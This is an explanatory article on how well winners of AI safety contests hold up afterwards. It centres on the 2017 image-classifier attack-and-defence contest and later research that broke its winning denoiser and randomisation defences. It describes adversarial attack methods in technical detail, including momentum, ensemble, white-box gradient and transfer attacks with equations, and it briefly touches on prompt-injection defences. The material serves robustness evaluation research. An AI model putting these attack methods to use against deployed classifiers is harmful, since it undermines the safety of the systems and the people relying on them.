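# How well winning solutions from AI safety contests transfer beyond the contest

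## What a safety contest measures and how its winners can be tested afterwards

An AI safety contest is a public competition in which independent teams work on the same problem in the security or reliability of machine-learning systems, and organisers rank the entries by a single score. Since 2017 organisers have asked teams to defend image classifiers against manipulated pictures, find behaviour deliberately planted in a model, tell deepfakes (synthetic or altered footage of people) from genuine video, and make a trained model forget some of its data. Winning methods influence later research. In medical image analysis, where contests have been common for well over a decade, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues observed in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018) that researchers treat winners as the state of the art and compare new methods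 with them.

A contest ranking shows only how the entries did on one evaluation. A winning solution transfers if it keeps its advantage under conditions the contest did not test. Checking this requires running the winner again on other data or against other attackers.

### How a contest works

The contest format is older than the platforms that now host it. The linguist Mark Liberman called it the common task framework. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) gives the statistician David Donoho's list of its parts: public training data with answers, a set of enrolled competitors, and a referee who runs each entry on test data that no competitor can access.

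*How to Host a Data Competition* (Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual arrangement in more detail. Teams build a method on the training data and submit predictions for a test set. The platform scores each submission, updates a public leaderboard, and usually limits how often a team may submit. The organisers split the test set in two. One part produces the public scores during the contest, and the other, whose scores stay hidden until the end, decides the winner. Some contests collect programs instead of predictions, so that entrants never see the final test inputs. Evaluation data that entrants never see is called a hidden test set, and it may resemble the training data or deliberately differ from it.

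The secrecy is imperfect because every reported score reveals a little about the hidden data. A team that submits often enough can tune its method to a test set it has never seen. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles, acknowledged this risk after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

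Organisers also have to set the scoring rule before the contest opens, so they cannot revise it based on what they learn from the entries, and the rule reduces performance on many different cases to one number. The choice of data matters just as much. Anderson-Cook and her co-authors ran a contest on detecting radioactive material from a moving vehicle, and their first simulated data covered a single stretch of one street. A team could have won by learning that street. The organisers wanted a method that would work on any American street, so they rebuilt the simulator before the contest began.

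A hidden test set is informative if its examples come from the same distribution as the training data and the cases the method will later be used on. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), most of them staff of the competition platform Kaggle, call this assumption a cornerstone in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. If it holds, any correlation a model learned in training, even one with no causal basis, will reappear in the test and in later use. The test score is then a fair estimate of future performance. In ordinary Kaggle contests, public scores have predicted the final ranking well.

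### Threat models, trojans and other terms

Safety contests add an opponent. The stated assumptions about that opponent are called the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal might be to cause any error, or a particular one, such as getting a malicious program classified as harmless. A typical limit on capabilities is that the attacker may change each pixel of an image only slightly. A white-box attacker knows the model and its defence in full, while a black-box attacker does not, but under some threat models can send inputs to the model and see its outputs.

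An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. A spammer might alter an advertisement's pixels so that a social network's filter lets it through, while people see the same advertisement as before. The spammer need not have the filter at hand, because an adversarial example made on one model often fools another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, put the rate of such cross-model success anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. (The research literature calls this property transferability, which has nothing to do with whether a contest winner transfers.)

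The best-known defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer searches for the small change to an input, within an allowed size, that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to classify the changed input correctly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as a min-max problem, in which training minimises the largest error the search can produce.

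A trojan is a hidden behaviour planted in a model, and the trigger is the input feature that sets it off. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a road-sign classifier that classified signs normally but labelled a stop sign as a speed limit when a particular sticker was on it. Ordinary testing would not reveal the trojan, since accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percent. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack or a trigger produces the intended behaviour. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports 85% accuracy on clean images and a 99.2% attack success rate for a similar trojaned sign classifier whose trigger was a Post-it note.

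Detectors of trojans or deepfakes usually give each case a suspicion score, and contests often grade the detectors by AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 means every bad case scores higher than every good one.

Distribution shift occurs when a method is used on a different kind of data from the data it was built on, and it doesn't require an opponent. In an example from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), developers train a tumour detector on tissue slides from a few hospitals, and then a different hospital uses it.

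### Why a fixed sample cannot stand in for an attacker

In an ordinary prediction contest, the outcomes do not depend on how the model works, whereas an attacker will send whatever inputs the model handles worst. Carlini and his co-authors illustrate the difference with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, so the system looks flawless on any realistic test set. An attacker does not choose inputs at random and may go straight to the one that fails.

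Contest scores can take some account of this. Suppose organisers run every defence *d* against a set *A* of attacks and record its accuracy under each. They can then compute two numbers:

$$\text{average score}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\text{accuracy}(d,a),\qquad \text{worst-case score}=\min_{a\in A}\text{accuracy}(d,a)$$

A defence that stops most attacks gets a high average score, even if one attack defeats it completely. The worst-case score is the accuracy under the single most damaging attack, which is closer to what a defender needs to know. But it covers only the attacks that were run, and a better attack could lower it, so it is an upper limit on the protection the defence gives. Athalye and his co-authors likewise point out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas the defender must show that no attack can succeed.

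Much therefore depends on who designs the attacks, and when. An oblivious attack comes from someone unaware that a defence is in place. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed, by someone who uses knowledge of how it works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which describes Google's work to protect its own model, says that non-adaptive tests give a useful baseline, while Carlini and colleagues consider oblivious attacks of very limited use. Neither would treat surviving such attacks as enough to show that a defence is secure, and the results of adaptive attacks support that caution. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked nine published defences under the threat model stated for each, and broke six completely and one partly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed twelve defences for language models,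 most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

The contest format is even harder to apply to language models. An image attack has a natural limit (small changes to the pixels) and an obvious criterion of success (a wrong label). Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that an attack on a language model can use any text, and that whether an answer counts as harmful is partly a matter of judgement. Trojan and deepfake contests have a similar problem, because organisers must make or collect the trojaned models and deepfakes themselves, while attackers outside the contest will choose their own triggers and software.

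### Fresh data, different data, adaptive attackers

The mildest way to re-test a winner is to repeat the original data collection and run the old entries on the new data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They drew new pictures from the same website and a similar period, and gave the annotators the same instructions. Some contests build such a test into their rules. The Konwinski Prize, a contest on repairing software, froze the submitted models for three months and then scored them on problems that programmers had reported in the meantime. In practically every contest, the hidden test set is meant to represent fresh data of the same kind, so a winner that fails on such data has failed at what the contest was meant to measure.

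Solutions face a harder test when the new data differs in kind from the training data. Koh and colleagues distinguish two such differences. The new data may come from sources absent in training, such as another hospital, or from the same sources in different proportions, so that a group that was rare in training becomes common. The stated conditions of most contests don't cover such data. Organisers can include it by building a hidden test set that deliberately differs from the training data, but this covers only the differences they thought of. For instance, models that cope with blurred or noisy images may still perform poorly on images from another collection.

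The threat model determines whether a contest's security claim covers adaptive attackers. A claim of security against white-box attackers includes adaptive ones. In the 2017 contest that Kurakin and colleagues organised, attackers could not query the defences, so an attack tailored to the winner breaks the rules. Carlini and colleagues consider beating a defence outside its stated threat model useful research, but they do not count it as a break, because the defence was never claimed to resist such an attack.

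But they are just as strict that nobody should count on keeping a defence's method secret, even where attackers cannot inspect the model. Contests make that secrecy especially hard to maintain because, as Sculley and colleagues note, they encourage and often require teams to share their code. An adaptive attack from outside the threat model therefore does not invalidate the contest result, but it is a strong reason not to deploy the winner.

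### Three ways to lose an advantage

"The winner did not hold up" can mean three things. Its absolute performance may have collapsed, meaning that it no longer does its job, regardless of how other entries score. A detector whose AUC falls to near 0.5 is an example. Its margin over a simple baseline may have disappeared, meaning that the baseline does about as well. Or its ranking may have changed because another entry overtook it.

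A solution can do well in a safety contest without working well outside it. In one invented contest, teams protect a classifier that recognises 40 types of road sign. The score is the share of attacked photographs that the classifier still reads correctly, and the baseline is a standard classifier that blurs each photograph slightly before reading it.

| Evaluation | Winner | Runner-up | Simple baseline |
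|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test set of the contest | 92% | 90% | 70% |
| Signs from another country | 38% | 35% | 15% |
| Same signs, a new type of attack | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Abroad, the winner misreads more than six signs in ten, far too many for use in a car. It still ranks first, and its margin over the baseline has grown from 22 points to 23, so it remains the best choice among the three methods. Under the new type of attack, which a slight blur happens to undo, the winner still scores a respectable 90% and leads the runner-up, but the extra work that won the contest now gives it only a one-point advantage over the baseline.

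How much of the winner's advantage over the baseline lasted outside the contest depends somewhat on the measure. The gap in error rates barely changed, from 22 percentage points in the contest (8% against 30%) to 23 outside it (62% against 85%). But the winner went from making about a quarter as many errors as the baseline to nearly three quarters as many, so part of its advantage was lost by that measure.

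The measures gave different results in the ImageNet re-test. The most accurate model on the original images fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new ones and slipped to third place, behind a model with the same score to one decimal place. AlexNet, a much older model that can serve as the simple baseline, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, so the first model's margin over it grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Recht and colleagues attributed the general fall mainly to slightly harder images, not to models tuned too closely to the old test set. An absolute drop may therefore reflect the new test more than the winner, and testers can only tell the difference if they run a baseline on the same data.

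Changes of rank need to be treated with care because a contest's ranking can depend on its choice of test cases and metric. Maier-Hein and colleagues re-ran the rankings of medical contests from 2015 on random resamples of the contests' test cases. With the most common metric, first place was stable in only 21% of the tasks. In one task, switching to a close variant of the same distance measure moved the algorithm ranked last of ten to first. If two entries scored almost the same in the contest, their swapping places later is weak evidence of anything, but the disappearance of a twenty-point lead is stronger evidence.

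### Suspected causes

If winners do lose their advantage, there are three possible causes to check against the record of actual contests. The first is the use of a fixed set of attacks. A team that knows roughly which attacks the organisers will run can train against them, and Kurakin and colleagues note that adversarial training tends to overfit to the attack used in training. The same problem has reappeared with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that a benchmark with fixed injections measures whether a defence recognises known attacks, but not how well it works once the attacker rewords them.

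Ensembling, or pooling the outputs of several models, is a less obvious reason that a winning solution might not transfer. It cancels errors that the models make independently, which may add the point or two that separates first place from fifth. It does not fix errors that all the models share, which an attacker can look for and unfamiliar data may expose. Sculley and colleagues report that combining the top entries of a Kaggle contest afterwards brings little or no further gain, which they take to mean that the winners have already extracted nearly everything the contest data can offer. Their finding does not show how much of that is useful outside the contest.

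Contest scores can also reflect quirks of the data or the scoring. In a Kaggle contest on finding artificial signals in radio-telescope recordings, the organisers had generated the signals at a lower numerical precision than the real background, and the resulting tiny difference in the averages was enough to tell the two apart. Entrants could also read the answers from the files' timestamps. Rando and colleagues warn that when one language model judges whether another has given a harmful answer, a defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly and still let through whatever the judge misses. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), on a contest for AI agents in industrial work, found that the outcome was sensitive to the numerical scale of the score's components.

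Different explanations for a win should produce different results in later tests. A winner that learned a fixed set of attacks should do well on fresh images under the same attacks and badly against an adaptive attacker. If a winner came first because of ensembling, its lead over simpler entries should shrink as the data change, perhaps without a dramatic collapse. Reliance on quirks in the contest data is harder to detect, because fresh data from the same production process will usually have the same quirks, and the winner will pass. Detecting it requires data made by someone else or a baseline that uses only the quirk.

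## The 2017 image-classifier defence contest and the break of its winner

In 2017 Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, organised a contest in attacking and defending image classifiers for the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). The winning defence classified 95% of attacked images correctly on average. Within a year, two research groups had cut the accuracy of classifiers it protected to 0%, although they used knowledge of the defence that the contest's attackers were not given. Later attacks that followed the contest's rules much more closely also defeated it on most images.

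### Rules and scoring

The contest had one track for defences and two for attacks. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack on the test images and then every defence on the altered images. Kurakin and colleagues report 107 defences and 156 attacks in the final round. Of the attacks, 91 were meant to make a classifier give any wrong label, and 65 were meant to make it give a particular wrong label that the organisers had picked.

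The final test used 5,000 photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset. The organisers kept them secret and gave the teams 1,000 other images to develop on. They divided the 5,000 into batches of 100 and randomly chose a limit for each batch, allowing attacks to change each pixel value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The largest limit is about 6% of the scale. Their software trimmed any change that exceeded the limit.

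Attackers knew that the other teams would defend their classifiers, but they could not inspect or query the defences. They had to make adversarial examples using their own models and hope that these would also fool the defended classifiers. A defence's good score could therefore support, at most, a claim of security against black-box attackers who cannot send queries.

The average score decided the ranking, and the organisers calculated worst-case scores only after the contest. Both scores counted only attacks that processed every image, so that crashes and timeouts would not affect the defenders' scores.

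### The winning denoiser

The winning team, from Tsinghua University, put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser, which Liao, Liang and colleagues describe in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), is a neural network meant to remove whatever an attacker has added to an image.

According to the contest report, the team first made training data by altering 20,000 ImageNet photographs, 20 from each category, with standard attacks on a range of models. For the contest entry, the team used 14 kinds of attack, all at the largest limit of 16. The denoiser could then learn from pairs of images, one clean and one attacked.

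The denoiser itself is a U-net, a type of network that first shrinks an image in stages to capture its broad content and then enlarges it again. Direct links between the shrinking and enlarging halves carry fine detail across, which the narrow middle of the network would otherwise lose. The team trained the network to predict only the attacker's changes, an easier task than redrawing the whole picture. If $x^*$ is the attacked image and $D(x^*)$ the predicted change, the cleaned image is

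$$\hat{x}=x^{*}-D(x^{*})$$

The team tried the obvious way to train such a network, penalising the difference between the pixels of the cleaned image and those of the original $x$, but it hardly helped. On attacks with a limit of 4 that targeted the classifier directly, accuracy rose from 14.5% without a defence to 20.0% with the denoiser, compared with 76.7% on clean images. The denoiser removed much of the noise, but the small remainder grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until it changed the classifier's output.

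The team therefore moved the comparison inside the classifier. It ran the clean and the cleaned image through the classifier, whose weights it left fixed, and penalised the difference between the outputs of a late layer $l$:

$$L=\lVert f_l(\hat{x})-f_l(x)\rVert_1$$

The version in the contest entry used the last convolutional layer, where the classifier represents objects and their parts more than individual pixels. This training raised accuracy on the same attacks to 73.7%. The denoised images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser removes some of the attacker's changes and adds changes of its own that push the classifier towards the right answer.

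For the contest, the team trained a separate denoiser for each of four existing classifiers and averaged the four outputs. The entry combined training against known attacks with ensembling, two of the features that might stop a winning entry from transferring beyond the contest.

The main doubt was about new attackers, because the method otherwise generalised well to new images and to new classifiers of the same general kind. Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser on 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories and tested it on the other 250, where it gave 73.9% accuracy on attacks with a limit of 4. A denoiser trained for one classifier also protected another. Against attacks made on a model not used in training, with a limit of 16, the denoiser gave 71.8% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for an adversarially trained classifier.

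### Random resizing in second place

The runner-up team took a public, adversarially trained classifier and added two random steps before it, without any new training. The first step enlarged each image from 299 pixels square to a random size of at least 310 pixels, and the second placed the result at a random position in a black frame 331 pixels square. The team classified 30 random versions of each image, some of them mirrored, and averaged the results.

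The idea was that an attacker's changes fit the classifier's exact parameters and the position of each pixel, so a small shift or change of scale should spoil them. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), the paper on this defence, gives some evidence for this. Even with only four positions for the image, adversarial examples that a multi-step attack made for one position often failed at another.

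The organisers' baseline was the same adversarially trained classifier without the random resizing and padding. It scored 0.773 and the randomised version scored 0.924, so these steps added 15 percentage points under the contest's conditions.

### One bad attack out of 145

The two scores give very different impressions of the same entries.

| Rank | Entry | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
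| 1 | Denoiser | 0.953 | 0.118 |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding | 0.924 | 0.252 |
| 4 | Median filter with adversarially trained classifiers | 0.912 | 0.292 |
| 24 | Entry with the highest worst-case score | 0.872 | 0.536 |
| 56 | Best baseline | 0.773 | 0.019 |

At least one attack, made without access to the defence, caused the winner to misclassify 88% of the images. The winner's worst-case score was also lower than that of the fourth-placed entry, which only smoothed each image over 2×2-pixel blocks and passed it to several adversarially trained classifiers.

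The reason this hardly affected the ranking is that the average was taken over so many attacks. The winner classified 691,044 attacked images correctly. Dividing by its score of 0.953164 gives 725,000 attempts, or 145 attacks on 5,000 images each, which means that 11 of the 156 attacks did not count. The cost of falling from 95% accuracy to 12% against one of the 145 was

$$\frac{0.95-0.12}{145}\approx 0.006$$

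The winner's lead over second place was 0.030. It could have failed just as badly against five more attacks and still have won.

The denoiser's advantage over the best baseline also depends on whether it is measured on average or in the worst case. On average the denoiser was 18 points ahead and made about a fifth as many errors. In the worst case it was 10 points ahead, with an error rate of 88% against 98%. The entry in 24th place led the baseline by only 10 points on average but by 52 in the worst case. Someone who expected attackers to find the most damaging method available would have had good reason to prefer that entry to the denoiser, although it too misclassified nearly half the images under its worst attack.

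The baseline was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its weights were public and several of the leading attack teams made their adversarial examples directly on it. In effect, these teams had white-box access to the baseline and black-box access to everything else. Both of the baseline's scores are probably lower than they would have been against attackers without a copy, which would exaggerate the winner's margin over it.

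### White-box attacks on both defences

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked the denoiser using the winning team's released code and trained models. They needed only an existing technique, projected gradient descent, which starts from a clean image and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.

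An oblivious attacker works out that direction for the classifier alone, and the denoiser then removes most of the resulting changes. But the denoiser is a neural network too, and an attacker who has it can treat the denoiser and the classifier $f$ as one longer network, $h(x)=f(x-D(x))$. Each step of the attack is then

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\,\nabla_x J\big(h(x_t),y\big)\Big)$$

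Here $y$ is the image's true label, $J$ measures the error, the gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows how each pixel affects that error, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ trims the total change back to the limit $\epsilon$. The attack cut accuracy to 0% with a limit of 4 out of 255, the smallest in the contest. Athalye and Carlini could also make the classifier give any label they chose, with a 100% success rate.

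A DeepMind group had already reached the same result. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) first repeated the winning team's style of test, using attacks generated against the undefended classifier, and measured 75% accuracy at a limit of 2. When they attacked the denoiser and classifier together at the same limit, accuracy fell to 0%. They use "obscurity" to mean the gap between a defence's accuracy under a given attack and under the best possible one. By this measure, 75 points of the denoiser's apparent robustness came from the weakness of the test.

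The randomisation defence needed a slightly different attack, because the attacker cannot know which size and position the defence will draw. The team behind it had tested attacks that covered a small, fixed set of 21 patterns, and had dismissed an attack on the whole range as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found a cheap way to do it. At each step they drew a few random transformations $t$, computed the gradient for each and averaged them, which works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

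$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\,J\big(f(t(x)),y\big)=\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\nabla_x J\big(f(t(x)),y\big)$$

The resulting image fools the classifier under nearly any resizing and padding. Accuracy fell from 32.8% under the team's own strongest attack to 0.0% under this one, which could change each pixel value by at most about 8 out of 255. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials. Uesato and colleagues used the same averaging with a limit of 2 and cut accuracy from 36% to about 1%.

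These experiments tested the ideas behind the two entries, not the complete entries. Athalye and colleagues put the random steps in front of an ordinary classifier, whereas the contest entry used an adversarially trained one. Uesato and colleagues chose to test each idea separately, arguing that adding other defences would not close the gap they had found. In principle, the same method can attack an average of four denoised classifiers, since it is also one long network. But a full entry might have kept some accuracy at small perturbation limits.

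*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes the denoiser as improving robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks, and cites its first place in the contest.

### Whether the white-box test was fair

The contest was not presented as a test of white-box security. Kurakin and colleagues wrote in their report that earlier defences based on cleaning up images had failed once attackers knew about them, but that such a defence can still work against black-box attackers, citing the winner as an example. Liao and colleagues argued that black-box attacks matter more in practice, since few attackers will have a complete copy of the model.

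The winning team was less careful in its paper. In the abstract, it claimed greater robustness to "either white-box or black-box" attacks, but its white-box tests used adversarial examples made on the classifier without the denoiser. The team acknowledged in a footnote that such attacks are properly called "oblivious". The white-box break therefore refutes a claim in the paper, but not the contest score. The randomisation team had explicitly argued that its defence held up against attackers who knew about it, so Athalye and colleagues broke that defence under conditions its designers had accepted.

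Athalye and Carlini's broader objection was that any serious attacker will consider that a defence may be in place and try to get around it. They argued that a black-box attacker may know which defence a system uses and lack only its exact parameters, and that defences that fail white-box tests tend to fail black-box ones too. Athalye and colleagues likewise think that a convincing threat model should let attackers know the model's architecture and training method and send it queries, none of which the contest allowed.

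The contest attackers were only partly oblivious, however. They could not adapt to a particular entry, but they could guess at common types of defence and prepare for them, and there were three development rounds before the final one. The fourth-placed defence team reported that attackers began to produce smoother changes during the contest, which fooled defences based on smoothing as often as 50–60% of the time.

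The critics are right about deployment, since the denoiser's code is public. But the 0% accuracy was measured against an attacker with the denoiser's gradients, so it does not show how often an attacker without them would succeed. That rate has to be measured, and cannot be inferred from the tendency that Athalye and Carlini describe. Uesato and colleagues, who had broken the denoiser themselves, still credited it with real progress against black-box attacks.

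In 2019, Carlini, Athalye, the contest organisers Kurakin and Goodfellow, and other colleagues wrote that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect.

### New attacks without access to the defences

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured how the winner fared against new black-box attacks. They reproduced the top three defences and attacked them under the contest's mix of limits. Several of the researchers had been on the second-placed team, and they turned their defence into an attack. At each step they randomly resized and padded the image before computing the gradient, so that the changes would not depend on the exact position of the pixels.

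The new attack did much more damage to its creators' own randomisation defence than to the winning denoiser. The randomisation defence misclassified 69.8% of the images, up from 45.7% under a re-run of the contest's top-ranked attack. The denoiser's error rate rose only from 14.9% to 20.0%. Its lead over second place had grown, and at this point it seemed to have kept its advantage against the kind of attacker the contest was designed around.

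In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) again attacked the contest's top three defences without querying them. Dong, Pang and their co-author Jun Zhu had been on the winning team. The researchers suspected that the defences relied on different parts of the image from those that ordinary classifiers use, so changes tailored to an ordinary classifier did not fool them. They therefore searched for changes that work on many slightly shifted copies of the image at once. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, but classifiers respond almost identically to slightly shifted images, so it is enough to compute one gradient and blur it.

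Dong and colleagues made all their adversarial examples on four ordinary classifiers, none adversarially trained. The baseline was therefore as unfamiliar to the attackers as the other defences were, unlike in the contest or in Xie and colleagues' test. The table gives the share of images each defence misclassified with a limit of 16.

| Attack | Denoiser | Random resizing and padding | Best baseline |
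|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 4.9% | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| Method of the contest's top-ranked attack | 38.6% | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| Method of Xie and colleagues | 57.7% | 51.7% | 45.9% |
| Same method with blurred gradients | 82.6% | 81.4% | 78.0% |

The denoiser was the best of the three only against the simplest attack. Against the strongest, its accuracy fell to about 17%, below the baseline's 22%. The randomisation defence, the baseline plus the two random steps, did no better than the baseline under any of the four attacks.

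The second row casts the most doubt on the contest result, because that attack method already existed in 2017. Once attackers could no longer build their examples on the baseline, the baseline resisted the method slightly better than the winning denoiser did. This suggests that much of the winner's 18-point lead came from the baseline's weights being public. The evidence covers only one set of four source models and the largest of the contest's perturbation limits. Xie and colleagues had found far fewer errors for the denoiser with other source models and a mix of limits.

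Unlike the white-box attacks, these attacks stayed within the contest's limits on pixel changes and sent no queries while making their examples. They are evidence against the winner under the conditions that the organisers promised to test, with two reservations. First, the attacks were tested on the 1,000 images that the organisers had released for development, not on the secret ones. Second, Dong and colleagues chose the amount of blurring after trying several settings on five defences, including the denoiser. No attacker in the contest could have done this, but the advantage applies only to the last row of the table.

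Later attackers needed only a single undefended classifier to make their adversarial examples. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting* (2021) reports that examples made this way had success rates of at least 78% against six defences, including the contest's top three.

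## Winning attacks of 2017 and a winning adversarially trained classifier of 2018

The Tsinghua team that won the 2017 defence track also won both attack tracks, with a small change to a standard attack. Researchers still use that change as a starting point in 2026, although many newer attacks fool more models. An adversarially trained classifier won the defence track of the follow-up contest in 2018. Classifiers of this kind, unlike the 2017 denoiser, kept some accuracy against attackers who had the full model, but much less than the winning designers' own tests had suggested.

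### The momentum attack

The attackers of 2017 had to make examples on one model, the source, that would also fool other models. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes a trade-off between two ways of doing this. With a classifier called Inception v3 as the source, an attack that changed the image in one large step failed on more than a quarter of the images even against Inception v3 itself. An attack that took many small steps fooled Inception v3 every time, but its examples fitted that model too closely and fooled a second classifier, Inception v4, on only 22.8% of the images, compared with 28.2% for the single large step.

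The team's solution was to keep a running total of the gradients and follow the total instead of the latest gradient:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The total $g$ starts at zero. The division stops steps with unusually large gradients from dominating the total, and $\mu$ sets how much of the old total carries over. With $\mu=0$, the method is the ordinary many-step attack. With $\mu=1$, all earlier gradients count equally. The contest entries used $\mu=1$, which was roughly the best value in the team's tests. The step size $\alpha$ is the limit on pixel changes divided by the number of steps. Momentum raised the success rate on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%.

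Dong and colleagues explain the gain by noting that different classifiers draw similar boundaries between categories, but each has small regions where it alone is wrong. An attack that always follows the latest gradient easily gets stuck in such a region, whereas the accumulated gradient changes direction less and can carry the image past it. Two measurements fit this explanation. Successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without, and as the number of steps grew from one to ten, the ordinary attack fooled other models less often while the momentum attack's success rate stayed high.

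They also suggest a simpler explanation, that steadier steps produce a larger total change. Suppose each pixel can change by at most 16 and the attack takes ten steps of 1.6. A pixel that moves up six times and down four ends only 3.2 from where it started, but one that always moves the same way ends 16 away. Part of the benefit may come from using more of the permitted change.

### Eight source models at once

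Momentum alone did little against adversarially trained classifiers. Examples made on a single ordinary model fooled the toughest of them at most 16% of the time. The team also attacked several models together, reasoning that an image that fools all of them probably exploits a weakness that other models share. It averaged the models' logits, the raw scores a classifier computes for each category before turning them into probabilities, and ran the attack on the average.

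In one test, the team attacked three ordinary models and then tried the examples on a fourth, Inception v3. The many-step attack without momentum fooled Inception v3 on 72.1% of images, and the momentum attack did so on 87.9%. Averaging the models' logits also worked better than averaging their probabilities (83.3%) or errors (81.9%). When the team left out an adversarially trained model and attacked the other six, momentum roughly doubled the success rate, to between 23% and 40%.

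The winning entry in the non-targeted track, where any wrong label counted, attacked eight public models at once. Four were adversarially trained, including the organisers' best baseline defence. Many defenders had built on the same public models, so the attacker had a copy of a large part of their defences.

This mattered even more in the targeted track, where the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. Kurakin and colleagues report that the team saw no targeted attacks succeed across models, so it attacked several commonly used models. Its winning score of 0.402, compared with 0.200 for the baseline, depended on other teams using those models in their defences. Every targeted attack in the contest had a worst-case score of zero.

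### A narrow win in the non-targeted track

An attack's average score was the share of its images misclassified across all defences, and its worst-case score was the share misclassified by the most resistant defence.

| Non-targeted attack | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Winner (momentum, eight models) | 0.782 | 0.136 |
| Runner-up (random image transformations, several models) | 0.777 | 0.341 |
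| Best baseline (one step) | 0.346 | 0.017 |

The winner more than doubled the baseline's average score but led the runner-up by only half a percentage point, and the top five entries were within 2.6 points of one another. The runner-up did much better in the worst case. It fooled every defence on at least a third of the images, while the winner fooled at least one defence on only 14%. As in the defence track, this difference did not show in the average, because each of the 105 defences could change it by at most one point.

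The runner-up, Sangxia Huang, averaged each gradient over several randomly distorted copies of the image. The following year, Xie, Zhang and colleagues published a similar idea in the diverse-input attack, which randomly resizes the image.

### The two attacks in recent comparisons

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a hundred attacks of this kind and compares them by type under common settings. In the main comparison of gradient methods, every attack used one source model (ResNet-50), 1,000 images, a limit of 16, and in most cases ten steps. The published averages include the source model, which nearly every many-step attack fools. The first column below averages only the other twelve models, five of which have defences.

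| Attack | Twelve other models | Adversarially trained model | 2017 winning denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 28.7% | 40.0% | 8.8% |
| Many steps, no momentum | 21.7% | 39.7% | 5.9% |
| Momentum | 33.1% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| GRA, a newer attack | 65.4% | 49.7% | 73.6% |

Adding momentum still improves the attack by 11 points. The momentum attack leads the one-step attack by only about 4 points, compared with 44 in the contest, where the winner used eight source models and the baseline did not. Much of the contest margin therefore seems to have come from the choice of source models. The newer attack fools about twice as many models as the momentum attack does.

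Newer attacks have overtaken the momentum attack after nine years, but it has held up better than its rank suggests. Several later gradient attacks in the comparison scored below it, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that earlier studies had not always compared methods fairly. They also use momentum as the default base for most other types of attack. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) likewise tests its refinement by adding it to the 2017 attack and seven related attacks.

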